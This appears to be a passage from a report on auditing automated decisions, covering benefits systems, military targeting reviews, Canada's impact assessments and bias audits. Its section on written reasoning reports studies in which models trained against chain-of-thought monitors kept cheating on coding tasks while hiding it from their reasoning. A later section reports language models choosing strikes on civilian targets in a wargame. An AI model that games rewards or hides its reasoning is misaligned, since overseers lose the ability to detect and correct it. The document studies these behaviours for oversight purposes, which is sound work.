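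This calculation requires a diagram showing which factors influence which others. When the researchers left out the direct link between sex and the decision, the result fell to 1.2%, even though the model was still discriminating. This was the same result as when they had planted no discrimination. An auditor who assumes that a forbidden influence does not exist may therefore get a result that seems to confirm that assumption.

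#### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can be very useful evidence. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning could catch far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions and outputs. It also found that training models against such a monitor helped at first, but too much of it produced models that still cheated and no longer revealed it in their reasoning.

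Google later did something similar by accident. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

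Over the same run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. Someone who checked only the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating much less. In a comparable run where Google calculated the penalty without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. That supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop in cheating-related words. The percentages come from a small run that wasn't part of any released model, so they may not apply elsewhere.

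Google and Anthropic have both made this mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the incidents at Anthropic. It warns that misleading reasoning can make deliberate misbehaviour look like an honest error, and that later models may inherit the problem if they learn from earlier models' reasoning. It also acknowledges that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning for the claims in its risk report.

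The benefits office could easily make the same mistake. If it penalised its model for every mention of a claimant's district, the model might stop mentioning the district but still use it. The office would then have lawful reasons on record for decisions that were unlawful. It could check for this by changing the postcode in several hundred files, selecting those where the decision reliably changed, and counting how often the model's reasoning mentioned where the claimant lived.

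#### Reading internal activity

As a neural network processes a file, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what patterns in these numbers represent. If they found a pattern that represented "lives in the north", they could suppress it and see whether the decision changed. In principle, this could reveal an influence that was missing from the model's stated reasons and that no tester had thought to look for.

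For a long time, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now concentrates on safety work likely to have an impact within about 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

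Written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. The better models become at this, the more a court would need tools that examine their internals. But the developers of these tools would not rely on them as their main safeguard, so they are weak proof that a particular refusal was lawful. For now, the tools' findings are more useful as leads for an investigator to confirm by other means.

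### What the office can prove from outside

If the office rents its model from a technology company, it can probably send in files and see the answers, but not examine the activations. It can still run altered-input tests, and the table shows how far these would go towards meeting different legal demands.

| Legal demand | What altered-input tests can provide |
|---|---|
| Tell a claimant which facts would have changed the result | Often a sufficient explanation, if it is short and clear |
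| Ignore a particular irrelevant fact, such as a postcode | Strong evidence about that fact and any substitutes tested |
| Ignore every irrelevant fact | Evidence only about the facts that someone thought to change |
| Consider a relevant fact, such as a hospital visit | Good evidence over many files, but sometimes unclear in one |
| Justify the decision in law | No justification, only the facts on which the decision depended |

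Testing a single file can mislead when the claimant has two good excuses. If Maria's letter said that her father was in hospital and that her car had broken down, removing either excuse alone might leave the decision unchanged because the other was enough. The office might then wrongly conclude that neither excuse had affected the decision. To check, it would have to remove both at once.

Because the legal question is what the system "actually applied", the office also has to keep each claimant's file as the system received it, along with the exact version of the software and its instructions. Testing a newer version may produce a clear explanation that differs from the older version's reason for the decision. If the software can give different answers to the same input, the office should test each alteration several times and report how often the result changed.

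Someone independent should be able to repeat the tests. CK could not check whether the claim of "equal weighting" was true, and other people's scores, which might have helped her, were partly their private data. A regulator or a court's expert could submit altered versions of her file to the firm's system and compare the results with the firm's explanation. This would not require the firm to publish its formula or CK to understand it.

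The office would still need someone to connect the facts to the law. A test can show that the system would have accepted an excuse if the claimant had sent a hospital letter, but not that the law allows an official to require one. The explanation may even prove the claimant's case. If the office told Colin's neighbour that it would have accepted her excuse from a different postcode, she would know why the system refused her, and her lawyer would need little other evidence to challenge the refusal.

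## Legal reviews of weapons

The benefits office can pay a claimant what it owes if it wrongly refuses her, but an army cannot undo a mistaken attack, so international law requires states to check a new weapon before they use it. This check suits bombs and guns fairly well because the person using them chooses the target, but it is much harder when a learning system helps to choose.

### Article 36

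Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, supplements the Geneva Conventions with rules for protecting civilians. Article 36 of the treaty requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A soldier can use almost any weapon unlawfully, for example by shooting a prisoner with an ordinary rifle, so reviewers concentrate on a weapon's normal or expected use.

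Some of the states that drafted the treaty wanted an international body to assess new weapons, but the idea did not win wide support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), by the lawyers Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja. Each state therefore reviews its own weapons. Lawyers in the armed forces or defence ministry usually do the reviews, with help from engineers and other specialists.

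Article 36 binds only the states that joined the Protocol. The United States and Israel did not join, and they review weapons under national policy without accepting that any treaty or custom requires it. In *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026), Goussac and Liivoja argue that such states have a duty to conduct reviews anyway. Under Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, states undertake to "ensure respect" for the law of war, and a state that uses military AI without checking whether it can do so lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. This argument is especially relevant to learning systems because Article 1 is not limited to new weapons or to the period before their use.

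States usually keep a review's findings and technical data secret, often for good reasons. Goussac and Liivoja suggest that states could still disclose how they conduct reviews, at what stages and against which standards. That would reassure other states a little, but outsiders still could not check the evidence. CK, the woman denied a phone contract, could at least ask a court to look at the credit firm's formula, but a family living near a military base usually has no way to find out how often the base's software mistakes a van for a missile launcher.

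### American policy on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban any particular weapon, as an official told Breaking Defense when the 2023 version came out. Human Rights Watch (2023) called that version an inadequate response to serious legal and ethical concerns. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI.

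On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered it to review the text every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also calls for standard methods of testing AI for national security. In late July the online law journal Just Security described the update as still pending and urged the department to tighten its definitions, because people use "autonomous weapons" to mean different things. Committees in both houses of Congress had approved provisions on the subject by then, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called final passage uncertain.

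A policy is useful as evidence only if people follow it. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by a congressional watchdog, which found that, according to officials, the Pentagon's AI projects do not always closely follow its AI guidelines. The watchdog's survey included target recognition projects. The guidelines are separate from the law of war, so this does not show that the Pentagon skipped any legal review, but it is a reason to ask for test results as well as the policy.

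### The steps of a review

Suppose an army is considering software that marks military vehicles in aerial photographs, so that an officer can decide whether to attack them. The reviewers begin with its intended use. They need to know what officers will do with the marks, how long they will have to consider each one and what else they will know about the vehicle, even if the supplier describes the software as a tool for sorting photographs. If officers will treat a mark as nearly conclusive, the software is in effect part of the weapon.

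The reviewers then identify the law that applies. Some treaties ban particular weapons, such as chemical weapons and blinding lasers, but none of them bans software that analyses photographs. The rules on conducting attacks are more relevant, especially distinction and proportionality.

Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge might meet this test while an army is moving supplies across it but no longer meet it a week later. People often call objects with both military and civilian uses "dual-use", but Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, points out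 that the law has no such category. Legally, a power station that serves both a barracks and a town is either a military objective or a civilian object.

Even when the target is a military objective, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, including verifying the target and choosing methods that minimize civilian harm. If they doubt whether someone is a civilian, the Protocol requires them to treat that person as one.

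The reviewers would next want to know where the test photographs came from, how many showed buses and tractors, and who decided the reference answers. They should also check construct validity, because not every military vehicle is a lawful target. The law protects military ambulances, for example, so a system could score 100% at recognising military vehicles and still mark every ambulance for attack.

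If the evidence is good enough for some uses but not others, the reviewers can set conditions. They might approve the software only for the terrain and seasons in the test, and only if an officer has time to check each mark against other information. Goussac and Liivoja think a robust review of military AI must state such conditions instead of just permitting or prohibiting the system, because the lawfulness of many systems depends more on how an army uses them than on their design.

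The review produces legal advice for whoever decides whether to buy or use the system. Goussac and Liivoja say that if the normal use would be unlawful, this advice should override any advice in favour. If it would be lawful, the decision-maker may still refuse for technical, strategic or ethical reasons. The conditions can protect people only if they also reach the officers who will use the software.

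### Why 99% accuracy can mean 9%

The usual measure of a conventional weapon's accuracy is how far its shots land from the aiming point. If half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of a marker on a test range, about half will probably land within 50 metres of the aiming point elsewhere, allowing for some wind and wear. The test result applies whether the aiming point is a marker or a tank, because a person has already chosen it.

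Software that helps choose targets can misidentify them, so a shell may land exactly where the officer aimed it and hit a school bus. How often such mistakes happen depends on the surroundings, including how many of the objects in the area are lawful targets.

Suppose a recogniser marks 99% of lawful targets (99% sensitivity) and leaves 99% of everything else unmarked (99% specificity). If 1 object in 1,000 is a lawful target, 100,000 objects include 100 lawful targets, and the recogniser marks 99 of them. It also marks 1% of the other 99,900 objects, or 999. Only 99 of its 1,098 marks are correct, or about 9%.

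The table shows how this share changes with the surroundings, although the recogniser stays the same.

| Lawful targets among all objects | Correct marks per 100,000 objects | Wrong marks per 100,000 objects | Share of marks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |

If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and π the share of objects that are lawful targets, the share of objects marked as lawful targets that are correctly marked is *s*π / (*s*π + (1 − *c*)(1 − π)).

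Developers often test a recogniser on roughly equal numbers of targets and other objects, because that measures both kinds of error efficiently. A supplier could then truthfully report that 99% of the recogniser's marks were correct in the test, and an army could find that 91% of them were wrong in use. Overall accuracy is no better a guide. In the last row, the recogniser is right about 99% of all objects, but a program that never marked anything would be right about 99.9% of them.

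For 99% of the marks to be correct in those surroundings, the recogniser could wrongly mark only about 1 in 100,000 of the objects that are not lawful targets. By the rule of three, supporting such a claim would take about 300,000 independent test objects of that kind with no wrong marks. New camouflage or an unfamiliar make of lorry could also change the error rates.

Having an officer check each mark helps, but perhaps less than it seems. If she keeps every correct mark and rejects nine out of ten wrong ones, about 99 correct marks and 100 wrong ones remain, so about half the marks she keeps would still be wrong. She may well reject fewer wrong marks if someone has told her that the software is 99% accurate.

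A human lookout who glanced at 100,000 objects with the same error rates would raise just as many false alarms. People usually gather more information before they act, though, and the law requires them to do what is feasible to verify a target. A mark that is correct 9% of the time can be a sensible reason to look again, but it would be very hard to defend as the only reason for an attack.

### Proportionality has no answer key

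Developers could in principle get reference answers for most vehicles by sending someone to look at them, but inspection can't establish whether an attack is proportionate, because no common unit measures both civilian deaths and military advantage. Lawyers usually judge proportionality by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time.

Reasonable commanders can disagree about how to weigh military advantage against harm to civilians. In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal in The Hague. It thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh the two differently. It also expected commanders from different military traditions to disagree in some close cases. A panel of commanders could therefore supply reference answers for extreme cases, but in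 close ones its majority view might mostly depend on who was on the panel.

The law concerns what the attacker expected, so later outcomes do not settle whether an attack was lawful. If a commander has good reason to believe that a building is empty, an attack that kills a family sheltering in the cellar may still be lawful. An attack expected to kill 50 civilians for a trivial advantage is unlawful, even if they happen to be away and nobody dies. A system trained to match death counts would learn the wrong answer in both cases.

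Armed forces sometimes set numerical thresholds for expected civilian deaths. According to research by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, cited by Drinkall, an American attack during the 2003 invasion of Iraq needed approval from the defence secretary or the president if planners expected 30 civilian deaths. In Afghanistan in 2008, the threshold for some attacks was reportedly 35. These thresholds determined who had to approve an attack, not whether it was lawful. Software could apply them perfectly, but an attack expected to kill 29 civilians, or even one, would still need a judgement about proportionality.

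Testers can still examine parts of the judgement. If a system estimates how many civilians an attack would harm, they can compare its estimates with what investigators later find, if anyone investigates. They can also check the system's consistency by doubling the expected civilian deaths and changing nothing else, which should never make it more willing to recommend the attack. A system that fails this test is clearly defective, but one that passes might still accept ten times as many deaths as any reasonable commander would.

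### What makes military AI hard to review

Goussac and Liivoja identify four features of military AI that make it harder to review than older weapons: its breadth, its limited reliability, the role of private companies and its constant development.

AI is a set of techniques that armies use for many purposes, including maintenance, intelligence and targeting. Some of the software that most influences an attack may never get a review because nobody classifies it as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole chain of software behind a strike as a weapon system. Reviewers may also have to consider more areas of law, such as human rights law if police-style operations take place outside an armed conflict.

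States could largely solve this problem by choosing to review more systems. In their 2025 article, Goussac and Liivoja warn against spending too much effort on whether a system counts as a "weapon". They favour an approach from the lawyer Damian Copeland, in which reviewers check whether international law regulates anything the system does. Under this approach, they would review the photograph software, whatever its supplier calls it, because officers use it to choose targets.

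Reliability is harder to assess. Reviewers have to foresee a weapon's effects in normal use, but a learning system's reasoning may be opaque and its performance may fall when conditions change. An enemy may also have tampered with its training data so that it misclassifies targets in circumstances that ordinary tests do not include. Because an enemy has a strong reason to look for such weaknesses, testing the system on even a large random sample of past photographs could give too favourable a result.

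The state has the legal duty to review a weapon, but private companies often hold the test data and the expertise. Trade secrets, secrecy rules and fear of liability can keep evidence from the reviewers, who may also lack the technical knowledge to use it. A state can require access to the data in its contracts, and it has much more leverage to do so before it buys the weapon than afterwards.

### Systems that change after the review

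The remaining difficulty is that AI systems keep changing. A review normally takes place at a set point, and a bomb that passes will change little over the next year. AI suppliers, however, update and retrain their systems, and some systems could keep learning in use. Goussac and Liivoja ask when a modification makes a system "new" enough to require another review.

Suppose the photograph software retrains itself every week on the officers' decisions. On a strict view, any change that could affect what it marks makes it a new weapon. The army then couldn't rely on evidence about an earlier version, but it would have to carry out 52 reviews a year. It couldn't complete them in time if each required several hundred thousand reliable reference answers. On a lenient view, the software is the same product with the same purpose, so one review is enough. But 52 small changes could add up to a system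 that behaves very differently from the one the reviewers approved.

A compromise is to repeat the review only when performance changes materially, but someone has to test the system to find out whether it has. The army could run every version on a fixed set of photographs and order a full review if the results changed by more than a stated amount. This would be fairly easy, and it would catch a version that suddenly started marking ambulances if the set included some, but it would miss changes in how the software treated anything not in the set.

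Learning from officers' decisions will also reinforce the software's mistakes if hurried officers approve nearly every mark. Its marks will then match the officers' decisions more and more often, and a careless reviewer might mistake this for improvement.

The army could prevent the software from learning during use. It would collect new photographs, have a panel supply reference answers, train a new version, and test it before release. This would delay updates, which may be serious if the enemy changes its vehicles and the old version no longer recognises them. An out-of-date recogniser can also endanger civilians. Still, this is the only one of these arrangements under which the reviewers' evidence applies to the software that officers are using.

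An army also needs to know when a system has changed. The American order of June 2026 requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Its stated purpose is to protect American forces, but it would also stop a supplier from secretly replacing the version that the lawyers had reviewed.

Lawyers can act before they settle the meaning of "new". If Goussac and Liivoja are right about Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, the duty to take reasonable steps continues throughout a system's use. It is more useful to ask whether the old evidence still applies to the weapon than whether the weapon is new.

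### A benchmark of targeting choices

Drinkall's study put language models in charge of countries in a simulated air conflict. Each simulation had six fictional countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which included messages, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five of the strikes were on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power facilities, and five on targets that the study classified as civilian: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

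Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Ten per model were set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. The table shows the average number of strikes per simulation by all six countries combined.

| Model | Civilian targets (95% interval) | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Dual-use targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
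| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

Llama chose significantly more civilian strikes than Gemini. GPT-4o's number was not clearly different from either, and the region made no significant difference to civilian strikes. The dual-use strikes were not necessarily unlawful, since many dual-use objects can be military objectives.

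Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use strike an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three historical attacks of each kind. The values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The models therefore chose more harmful strikes as the conflict went on, which a test of a single decision would not have shown.

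The six countries could make up to 252 choices in a simulation. A program that made all 252 at random would have struck about 42 civilian targets, so even Llama avoided most opportunities to strike them. This is a weak defence, because an officer who ordered an attack on a refugee camp could not excuse it by pointing to the camps he had not attacked.

The study is good evidence that these models sometimes chose options that no lawful commander could approve, but weaker evidence of how often they would do so elsewhere. Half the options listed were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and because all six countries ran on the same model, one country's attack could provoke the others. The models are also old now, and armies may use versions with different training. Drinkall presents the results as a comparison between models, not as a prediction.

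The benchmark tests only part of distinction. The list told the models what each target was, so they never had to work out whether a blurred building was a hospital. The benchmark does not test proportionality, because the study estimated civilian deaths but put no value on the military advantage. A high average number of estimated deaths could therefore come from either a model that gave little weight to civilian deaths or one that attacked only when the advantage was very large.

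### Whether any test could be enough

Some lawyers and philosophers think that no test result, however good, could justify letting a machine decide whom to attack. Drinkall quotes the law professor Marco Sassòli as saying that "only human beings are addressees of International Humanitarian Law". A language model can't break the law of war because that law doesn't apply to it. The rules on precautions are addressed to the people who plan or decide on an attack, and the philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that they implicitly require human judgement. On this view, even if a machine always hit lawful targets, the legal duty would be unmet because no person would have judged whether the attack was proportionate.

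Others think the effect on civilians matters most. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do, since they need not act out of fear or anger. If an army could kill half as many civilians by relying on software, more civilians would die if it insisted on human judgement, and it would not help them that a human had made the mistake. This is a serious argument, and the software should be compared with real commanders, who get tired and frightened, rather than with an ideal one.

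Sassòli's point does not settle the dispute, because people on both sides can accept it. Sassòli has also written that autonomous weapons might have advantages for compliance. If only people are bound by the law, then the commander who switches a system on is responsible for what follows. The two sides disagree about whether deciding at that moment on a whole class of future targets counts as judging each attack. It is easier to say that it does if the system will run for ten minutes in a place the commander can see, and much harder if it will run for a month in a city, where the value of a target and the number of civilians near it will keep changing.

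The argument from effects fits existing law poorly. An officer who shells a building without trying to find out what it is has broken the rule on precautions, even if it turns out to be an ammunition store, while one who checks carefully and makes a reasonable mistake may have broken no rule. Because the law of war regulates conduct and judgement as well as results, a low error rate cannot prove compliance with all of it. Someone who argues that only effects should matter is partly proposing to change the law.

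But anyone who insists on human judgement still needs test results. To judge when a recogniser's mark deserves any weight, a commander needs to know that 91% of its marks will be wrong and how that figure changes from a desert to a town. Reviewers also need evidence about the officers. They could run exercises in which some of the marks are deliberately wrong and count how many the officers reject. If the officers approved nearly everything within a few seconds, the army could not honestly describe their approval as an independent check.

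States have not agreed on how much human involvement the law requires. They also have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The American directive refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that Britain uses "appropriate human oversight", that NATO uses "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. These phrases are all standards, so reviewers have to interpret them before they can test a weapon against them.

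Goussac and Liivoja conclude that national reviews cannot resolve such questions, because a review applies existing law and does not create common rules. If one state requires an officer to judge every target and another does not, they could test the same software, get the same error rates, and reach opposite decisions, and testing it on more photographs would not reduce their disagreement.

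## Algorithmic impact assessments

States usually keep weapons reviews secret, but Canada publishes its checks on the software that helps federal officials decide about benefits and visas. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019, and departments have had to comply since April 2020. The directive requires a department to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before using software that makes or supports decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests.

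### Canada's questionnaire

The department fills in an online questionnaire when it starts designing the system and again before the system goes into use. It publishes the second result and updates it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The current questionnaire, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards.

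| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, such as the reasons for automating | 10 | 22 |
| System, such as who built it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm, such as whether it can explain its outputs | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data, such as the use of personal information | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
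| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk score, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's impact level. Level I (little to no impact) goes up to 25%, Level II (moderate) to 50%, Level III (high) to 75%, and Level IV (very high) to 100%. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points reduces its risk score by 15%. For example, a system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the risk score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system moves to Level II, but with 61 mitigation points it would stay in Level III.

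According to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the Secretariat sets the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others. The percentages are therefore not probabilities of harm. Data questions carry slightly more points than impact questions, and a system with the worst possible answers to the impact questions would get only 31% from those answers. It would need more than 30 further points to reach Level III.

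The Secretariat also tells officials who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it can understate risks. A department that had never checked whether its system works worse for some groups could get a lower risk score than one that had checked and found a problem.

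### What each level requires

At every level, departments must consult their lawyers, test for bias, monitor results and tell people how to challenge a decision. Other duties increase with the level. The table follows the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of later amendments. The exception is the row on peer review, which follows the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

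| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the public | Plain notice | Plain notice | Notice pointing to a published explanation | As Level III |
| Explanation | General account of how the system works | Also individual reasons for a refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
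| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

If the benefits office's system for judging good cause were rated Level II, it could refuse Ada without any official reading her file. At Level III, an official would have to make the final decision.

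Peer review is the main outside check. The department chooses the reviewers, who should normally have at least five years of relevant experience and must disclose conflicts of interest, including payment. They check the department's answers against its documents, confirm the impact level, and examine evidence about bias, data quality and performance. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

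A good reviewer could catch a false answer or a badly designed test. But the guide doesn't require reviewers to reproduce the system's results, and it gives them access to the model only "where possible". A reviewer could therefore approve a well-documented system without seeing how it decides a difficult case. And if a department wrongly places its system in Level I, the lowest level, no reviewer has the chance to notice the mistake.

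### A published assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concerns Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. When new information arrives about a claim, officials recalculate the benefit. This creates about 300,000 tasks a year, and there were more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the claims with no predicted change and have officials work on the others. Its *How we use advanced analytics, automation and other technologies to improve services* lists the system among those now in use.

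On an earlier version of the questionnaire, the system scored 30 risk points and was rated Level I. Eighteen of those points came from questions about data. Three of the department's answers scored zero: that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, that the stakes were not very high, and that the system made no assessments requiring judgement or discretion.

The answer about discretion is reasonable, since calculating a benefit rate is closer to arithmetic than deciding whether someone had good cause. Reducing the backlog is also a sensible aim, because a backlog delays money for people who are owed it. But other answers look careless. The department used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to answer six questions. Two of them asked why the system would have little effect on people's rights and on their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. The paragraph describes the system's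 benefits and doesn't address either question. The department also said that the system exchanges data with other IT systems, and later said that it has no connections to any other system.

The only performance figure is that the model is 90% accurate at spotting claims where the benefit would stay the same, which could mean two things. It could mean that the model recognises 90% of the claims that need no change. If 800 of 1,000 claims need no change, the model would correctly close 720, but the figure does not show how many of the other 200 it would also close. Or it could mean that 90% of the claims the model closes need no change, in which case 100,000 closed claims would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit. The department acknowledges that the worst mistake would be to close a claim when the person was due more money, yet it rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little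 to no impact".

Officials check a random sample of the claims with no predicted change, which is a good safeguard. Those checks could produce an error rate with an upper bound, but the assessment doesn't include their results. Officials also recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it, but this safeguard is weaker because someone who does not know she was underpaid has little reason to ask. At Level I, the department did not have to give notice that it was using the system or get a peer review.

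Another of the department's systems is closer to the problem of good cause. It reads employers' comments about why someone's job ended, which can matter greatly because Canada may refuse benefit to a person who quit without just cause. According to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, published in 2021, the model may adjust the official reason on the form only under four conditions:

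- It classifies the comment as giving a reason for the job's end.
- Its confidence exceeds a threshold set for that reason.
- The comment is generally consistent with the reason already on the form, under the rules that officials use.
- The comment contains no additional information, such as dates or amounts of money.

Otherwise, an official reads the comment as before. The department emphasises that the model does not decide the claim, though it can change a fact that officials may use to decide it. The conditions are specific enough that someone could test them by showing experienced officials the originals of 300 forms that the model had changed, and counting how often they would have left the reason unchanged.

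### What the answers are evidence of

A completed questionnaire is evidence of which harms a department foresaw and which safeguards it promised. It does not measure how often the system's decisions are lawful. A department earns points for reporting that it has a documented process for testing its data for bias, whatever the tests found. In the Employment Insurance assessment, the department said that it had such a process and that the information was not public.

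Many answers also depend on who gives them. The benefits office might consider losing a week's benefit a modest harm that it could reverse by paying the money later. Ada would probably disagree if the electricity company had cut her off in the meantime. Both answers could be honest and still lead to different impact levels.

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) found similar weaknesses in a Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews: apparently subjective yes-or-no questions with no room to elaborate, and little discussion of why the tool might produce bad effects. This criticism covers one assessment on an older form, but the Employment Insurance assessment has much the same problem, even where the form asked for an explanation.

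*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in a related record, Canada's public register of AI systems. The entries came from 42 federal institutions, and 86% of the systems were for internal use. The entries described what the systems could do and how they would save time, but obscured the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that people need to operate them. The paper warns that such records could turn accountability into "a performative compliance exercise". The study did not audit the systems themselves, so it shows that the public record is incomplete but does not show that the decisions are bad.

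The most useful study would check each factual answer in a sample of published assessments and compare the predicted harms with what happened after the systems launched. Nobody seems to have published such a study for Canada's assessments as a whole.

### Europe and New York

The European Union's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies that use high-risk AI and from some private users, such as banks that score people's creditworthiness. A benefits office would have to do one before using a system to decide who keeps a benefit. It would describe how and how often it would use the system, who might be affected, the specific risks to them, how people would oversee the system, and what it would do if harm occurred. It would then notify the regulator of the results. The duty was to begin in August 2026, but that year's amendments to the Act postponed it to 2 December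 2027.

The assessment would leave the office with the same gap as in Canada, since none of these items is an error rate. The Act has separate accuracy requirements, but they fall mainly on the company that supplies the system, and its tests may not cover the office's own claimants. Chiara and Galli compare this assessment with the EU's separate assessments for data protection and for the risks of large online platforms.

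New York City requires employers to measure bias instead of forecasting it. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to choose staff have had to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio.

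This number is much harder to replace with a stock paragraph, but it measures only one aspect of good hiring. A tool that picked applicants by tossing a coin would have ratios close to 1 but would not help find a competent nurse. Similarly, the benefits office could accept excuses from men and women at equal rates and still misjudge most of those excuses.

Compliance also appears to have been poor. For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing is exempt or ignoring the law.

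In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city had received only two complaints in two years, which is not very surprising, since a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved.

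### Amsterdam's welfare trial

Amsterdam did much more than fill in a form when it wanted software to help choose which welfare applications officials should investigate for errors or fraud. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and choose them more fairly. An investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw made the story public in June 2025.

The system, called Smart Check, scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and whether they had received benefits before. The developers left out nationality and gender, and chose a type of model whose workings people could understand. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

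The city then consulted outside experts and tested the model for bias on past cases. The first version wrongly flagged applicants from non-Western backgrounds more often than others, even though it had no information about nationality. The developers gave some training cases more weight than others, and in further tests the difference largely disappeared. The city also consulted a council that represents welfare recipients. Its members objected to the whole project because they doubted that the city should treat applicants as suspects.

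In 2023 the city ran Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications over three months. It flagged more people for investigation than officials did, and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The groups it wrongly flagged more often had also changed, and were now Dutch nationals and women. The city ended the project that November.

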